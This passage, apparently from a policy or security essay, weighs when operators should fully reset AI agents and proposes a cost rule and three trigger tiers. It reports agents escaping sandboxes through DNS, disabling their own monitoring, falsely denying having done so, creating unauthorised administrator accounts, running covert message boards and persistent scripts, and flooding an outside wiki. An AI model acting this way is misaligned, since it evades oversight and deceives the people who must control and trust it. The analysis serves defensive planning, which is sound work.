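Suppose a company does 52,000 resets a year but has the staff for only 50 full ones. If it chooses those 50 at random, it will cover about 0.1% of the footholds. Now suppose that 200 of the resets follow an alarm, and that these include half of all footholds. Choosing 50 of those 200 at random would cover 12.5% of the footholds, over 100 times as many, even though the alarms miss half.

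OpenAI is developing a similar framework to define which behaviours require escalation and how staff should respond to each level of severity. Its examples of behaviours to escalate are trying to get around a boundary, coordinating between agents or runs without authorisation, and getting around another company's security controls. OpenAI hasn't announced which of these would require a full reset.

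Operators also have to decide how much evidence should trigger this standard. CISA required federal agencies to carry out an eviction only if they found further hostile activity. For other organisations, possible exposure was enough for CISA to recommend one. CISA (2021) "strongly urges all potentially impacted organizations" to invest in the full eviction steps, while acknowledging that some would need outside help.

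### Making the presumption cheap

If a full reset cost only $50 more than a light one, few operators would need to argue about evidence. Google argues in a handbook chapter on recovering from attacks that well-designed systems can be easy to recover, whether they are one machine or a complex application. Thoughtworks' *The three Rs of security* (2018) describes how automation lets organisations replace credentials and rebuild systems within minutes or hours. The consultancy placed the technique in its "Assess" category, for techniques it suggests organisations explore.

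Automation can't cover some cases, such as work that a person has to review. An operator that uses it still needs a rule for those cases, but can apply the full standard to the rest without much debate.

### Reasons to be stricter with agents than with intruders

#### Agents act quickly

An agent can do a lot before anyone stops it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numerical ones. According to a Romanian news report, Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, monitoring detected this about 15 minutes later and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. But nobody stopped the run for about two and a half hours.

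An agent's speed is mainly a reason to suspend it sooner. What the agent can leave behind also depends on its access. Even a fast agent can't leave anything outside a properly sealed machine. Speed matters more if the agent has wide access, because it can make more changes before anyone responds.

#### Many instances can use the same leftovers

An intruder's back door usually serves the group that installed it, but any instance that finds what an agent left behind may be able to use it. Agents on OpenAI's message board invented a way to sign their messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Wijk and colleagues found that a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted this method.

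But leftovers spread this way because the agents share a service. An operator can fix the problem by resetting the service and every agent that uses it, without applying the full standard to agents that share no storage or credentials. This argument is therefore more useful for deciding how many agents a reset should cover than how often operators need one.

#### The operator starts the next instance

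The most persuasive reason for being stricter with agents than with intruders is that operators give the next agent access. An evicted intruder has to find a way back into the network, while a new agent is given a login, a machine and often the same task. The new agent may therefore be able to use something the previous agent left behind that an outsider couldn't reach.

The operator can reduce this risk by starting the new agent on different machines with fewer permissions. But operators usually restart an agent because they want the same work done, and that work may require the same access.

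### Reasons to be less strict

#### The operator controls the logs and boundaries

CISA had to infer the SVR's actions from the traces it left, but an agent's operator can record every command and decide which systems the agent may enter. With good records, the operator may be able to show that a light reset is enough.

These controls are less reliable if the agent can change them. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October. In one, an agent doing a repair switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team because of an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search. In the other, an agent removed a monitoring connection from a program it was moving, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. Both agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission.

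Agents can also leave things outside the operator's systems. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Rebuilding OpenAI's machines would not have removed those posts. An operator who controls the logs and boundaries can therefore justify a light reset only if the agent couldn't alter the logs and the logs cover everything it sent outside.

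#### Most agents show no sign of trying to persist

OpenAI spent five months monitoring tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents' work. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that no real conversations reached the highest severity level, which covers serious problems such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests. The monitor also caught every interaction that employees had reported separately, although employees can report only what they notice.

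This is good evidence against treating every coding agent as a determined intruder. But a monitor designed to detect misbehaviour may miss accidental leftovers, so a low alert rate doesn't show that leftovers are equally rare.

#### A leftover does nothing until something uses it

A stolen password in a forgotten file is harmless if nobody opens the file, and so is a planted instruction that no agent retrieves. An operator that replaces everything will therefore spend much of its effort on leftovers that would never have caused harm.

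Some leftovers, however, act without further help. In July, OpenAI's agents wrote scripts that sent information to the message board when the test's scorer read a certain file, even if the agent that wrote the script had already shut down. Wijk and colleagues counted 351 such messages, some of them false alarms. On Hugging Face's servers, a program that the agents installed checked for new commands every five seconds. The argument is sound for passive leftovers, and an operator can allow for it when estimating the average loss from a foothold.

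### When does a full reset pay for itself?

An operator can compare the two kinds of reset using four quantities:

- **p** is the probability that a light reset leaves a foothold.
- **L** is the average loss from such a foothold.
- **d** is the share of that risk that an eviction-grade reset removes.
- **C** is the extra cost of an eviction-grade reset over a light one.

After a light reset, the expected loss is pL. After an eviction-grade reset, it is p(1 − d)L, and the operator has also spent an extra C. The eviction-grade reset is therefore worthwhile when pL > p(1 − d)L + C, which simplifies to:

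p × d × L > C

Suppose a full reset costs $20,000 more than a light one. In the coding-agent example, the full reset needed 64 more staff hours, which would cost $6,400 at $100 an hour and leave $13,600 for downtime and other disruption. If d is 0.8 and L is $2 million, the break-even probability is 20,000 ÷ (0.8 × 2,000,000) = 1.25%, or one in 80. At p = 5%, the full reset would prevent an expected loss of $80,000. At p = 0.5%, it would prevent an expected loss of only $8,000, which is less than its extra cost.

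L is an average over all footholds, including those that are never used. If one foothold in 20 leads to a $40 million loss and the others cause no harm, L is $2 million. d covers only the risk from leftovers, not from unfixed flaws or learned behaviour.

#### How privileges change the answer

More powerful agents can cause larger losses, but they also cost more to reset. The figures below are invented and use d = 0.8 throughout.

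| What the agent could do | Extra cost, C | Average loss, L | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise public web pages | $2,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
| Alter 100 test machines that hold no secrets | $50,000 | $100,000 | 62.5% |
| Change one code repository | $8,000 | $200,000 | 5% |
| Read 40 stored secrets and alter several company systems | $20,000 | $2 million | 1.25% |
| Read the company's signing key | $400,000 | $100 million | 0.5% |

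An operator needs more evidence to reset the agent with 100 test machines than the one with a single repository, because the reset costs more and the agent's leftovers could do less damage. The secrets an agent can read may therefore matter more than the number of machines it can alter. Resetting the agent that could read the signing key costs 20 times as much as resetting the one with 40 secrets, but the possible loss is 50 times as large, so the operator should reset it on weaker evidence.

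Greater access can also raise p, because the agent has more places to leave something. But d may not stay the same. If half of the risk comes from copies that the agent left on other companies' sites, and the operator can't remove them or make them useless, d can't exceed 0.5.

#### When the probability is unknown

Nobody has measured p for ordinary agents. If p could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the full reset in the $2 million example would prevent an expected loss of $1,600 to $160,000, so the rule could support either choice. FlipIt has the same problem. *When to Reset Your Keys* points out that FlipIt's solution requires the defender to know how long an attack takes and what it costs the attacker.

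The rule is still useful if the operator can judge which side of the threshold a case is on. The chance of a foothold is probably well above 1.25% if an agent stole credentials and created an administrator account, and well below it if the agent only read public pages. The rule helps least with cases in between, such as when an agent contacted an unknown server and nobody can tell why.

An operator could narrow the range by auditing a random sample of its light resets. To be 95% confident that p is below 1.25%, it would need about 240 audits that find no footholds, assuming the audits catch every foothold. If they catch only half, it would need about 480. The result would apply only to agents with similar access and work.

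#### When the loss has no clear limit

The rule also breaks down when the operator can't set an upper limit on L. If L were $2 billion and the other figures stayed the same, the break-even probability would be one in 80,000. Few operators could show that their risk was lower than that, so most would have to do a full reset every time. For 1,000 agents reset weekly, the extra cost would be $1.04 billion a year.

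An operator that can't limit the loss from an agent should reduce the agent's access before deciding how to reset it. Moving the signing key out of the agent's reach could lower L with much less effort than a full reset every week.

People other than the operator may also bear much of the loss. Mediafax reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that got around security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. An operator that counts only its own losses will do fewer full resets than everyone else would want.

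### Three tiers for agent resets

An operator can't calculate p during an emergency, but can decide in advance which observations call for a full reset. CISA's three categories suggest a scheme for agents:

| Tier | Closest CISA category | Observable triggers | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1: never ran the affected software | Complete records show none of the triggers below | Light reset |
| 2 | 2: exposed, with no evidence of further activity | The agent read a planted instruction or a secret it wasn't given; tried to cross a boundary and failed; made an unexplained outside connection; or left a gap in the records | Suspend and investigate; then replace the secrets it could read, discard its memory and rebuild its own machine |
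| 3 | 3: evidence of further activity | The agent got into a system or used a credential outside its assignment; created an unauthorised account; exchanged messages with agents it was meant to be isolated from; or disabled monitoring with no independent record of what followed | Eviction-grade reset covering every instance with the same access |

Tier 1 requires evidence, as Category 1 did. CISA expected agencies in Category 1 to be able to confirm through forensic analysis that the malicious file had never been on their systems. It also warned organisations not to assume they were safe just because they had never used an affected version of Orion. Similarly, the absence of an alert isn't enough to place an agent in Tier 1.

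The middle tier needs a deadline, or an operator could leave difficult cases there indefinitely. For example, the operator could suspend the agent for up to five working days, then move it to Tier 3 unless records showed that it had gone no further. CISA similarly told agencies to "assume breach" when they couldn't investigate.

An agent that could read a signing key or a large store of secrets should go straight to Tier 3 if it meets any Tier 2 trigger, because the possible loss is too large for the operator to wait for confirmation. A routine reset of the same agent could stay in Tier 1 if the records were complete, but the operator should audit such resets more often.

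The triggers also need precise wording. In reviewing the September incident, OpenAI found that staff or systems had sometimes counted an attempt to reach the internet as failed because the agent didn't get the information it was seeking, even though its requests had reached outside services. An attempt should count as failed only if the network blocked it.

Tier 3 should also require the operator to explain how the agent got its access and why it tried to, and to change whatever caused both, before restarting it. An operator who can't explain the behaviour should restart with a different model or much less access. This goes beyond an eviction-grade reset, which deals only with what the agent left behind.

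### Applying the tiers to 5 July 2026

The unauthorised account that OpenAI's responders found on the package server on 5 July would have been enough by itself to put the case in Tier 3. The responders also recognised an administrator-level compromise, which they could classify without knowing about the message board or the agents' motives.

The rule gives the same answer for almost any plausible figures. If a light reset had a 50% chance of leaving a foothold and d was 0.8, a full reset costing an extra $1 million would have been worthwhile for any average loss above $2.5 million.

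OpenAI rebuilt the server and revoked the agents' credentials, but Tier 3 would also have required it to stop every agent with the shared login, trace the secrets an administrator of the server could have read, and check other places the agents had used. OpenAI's timeline records agents exchanging messages on a "second" package server on 17 June, and OpenAI hasn't reported whether responders examined that server in July. In May, agents in an unrelated research workload set up two relay programs on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has found no evidence linking the relays to the July attack, but they show that a search limited to OpenAI's own machines could have missed programs that agents had set up elsewhere.

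None of this would have closed the unknown flaw that agents used on 8 July, or removed their learned tendency to build message boards. The restart condition is more likely to have made a difference. By 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests, it knew how agents had become administrators but not why they kept trying to get around the limits. Under Tier 3, it would have had to keep the tests closed, use another model or withdraw the package server until it knew why. This could have delayed the tests for weeks.

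The triggers would also have applied before 5 July. An internal team saw agents using the message board around 26 May, about 40 days before the first cleanup, and responders noticed the board on 27 June. Either observation was enough for Tier 3. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

This is an easy test, because the triggers are based on what went wrong in the same incident. A fairer test would apply them to a large set of ordinary agent records and count the false alarms. OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents produced roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, which suggests how many cases there might be. A full reset for every alert, at an extra $20,000 each, would have cost an extra $20 million. If investigators had put one in ten of the alerts in Tier 3, the full resets would have cost an extra $2 million, plus the time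 to investigate all 1,000.
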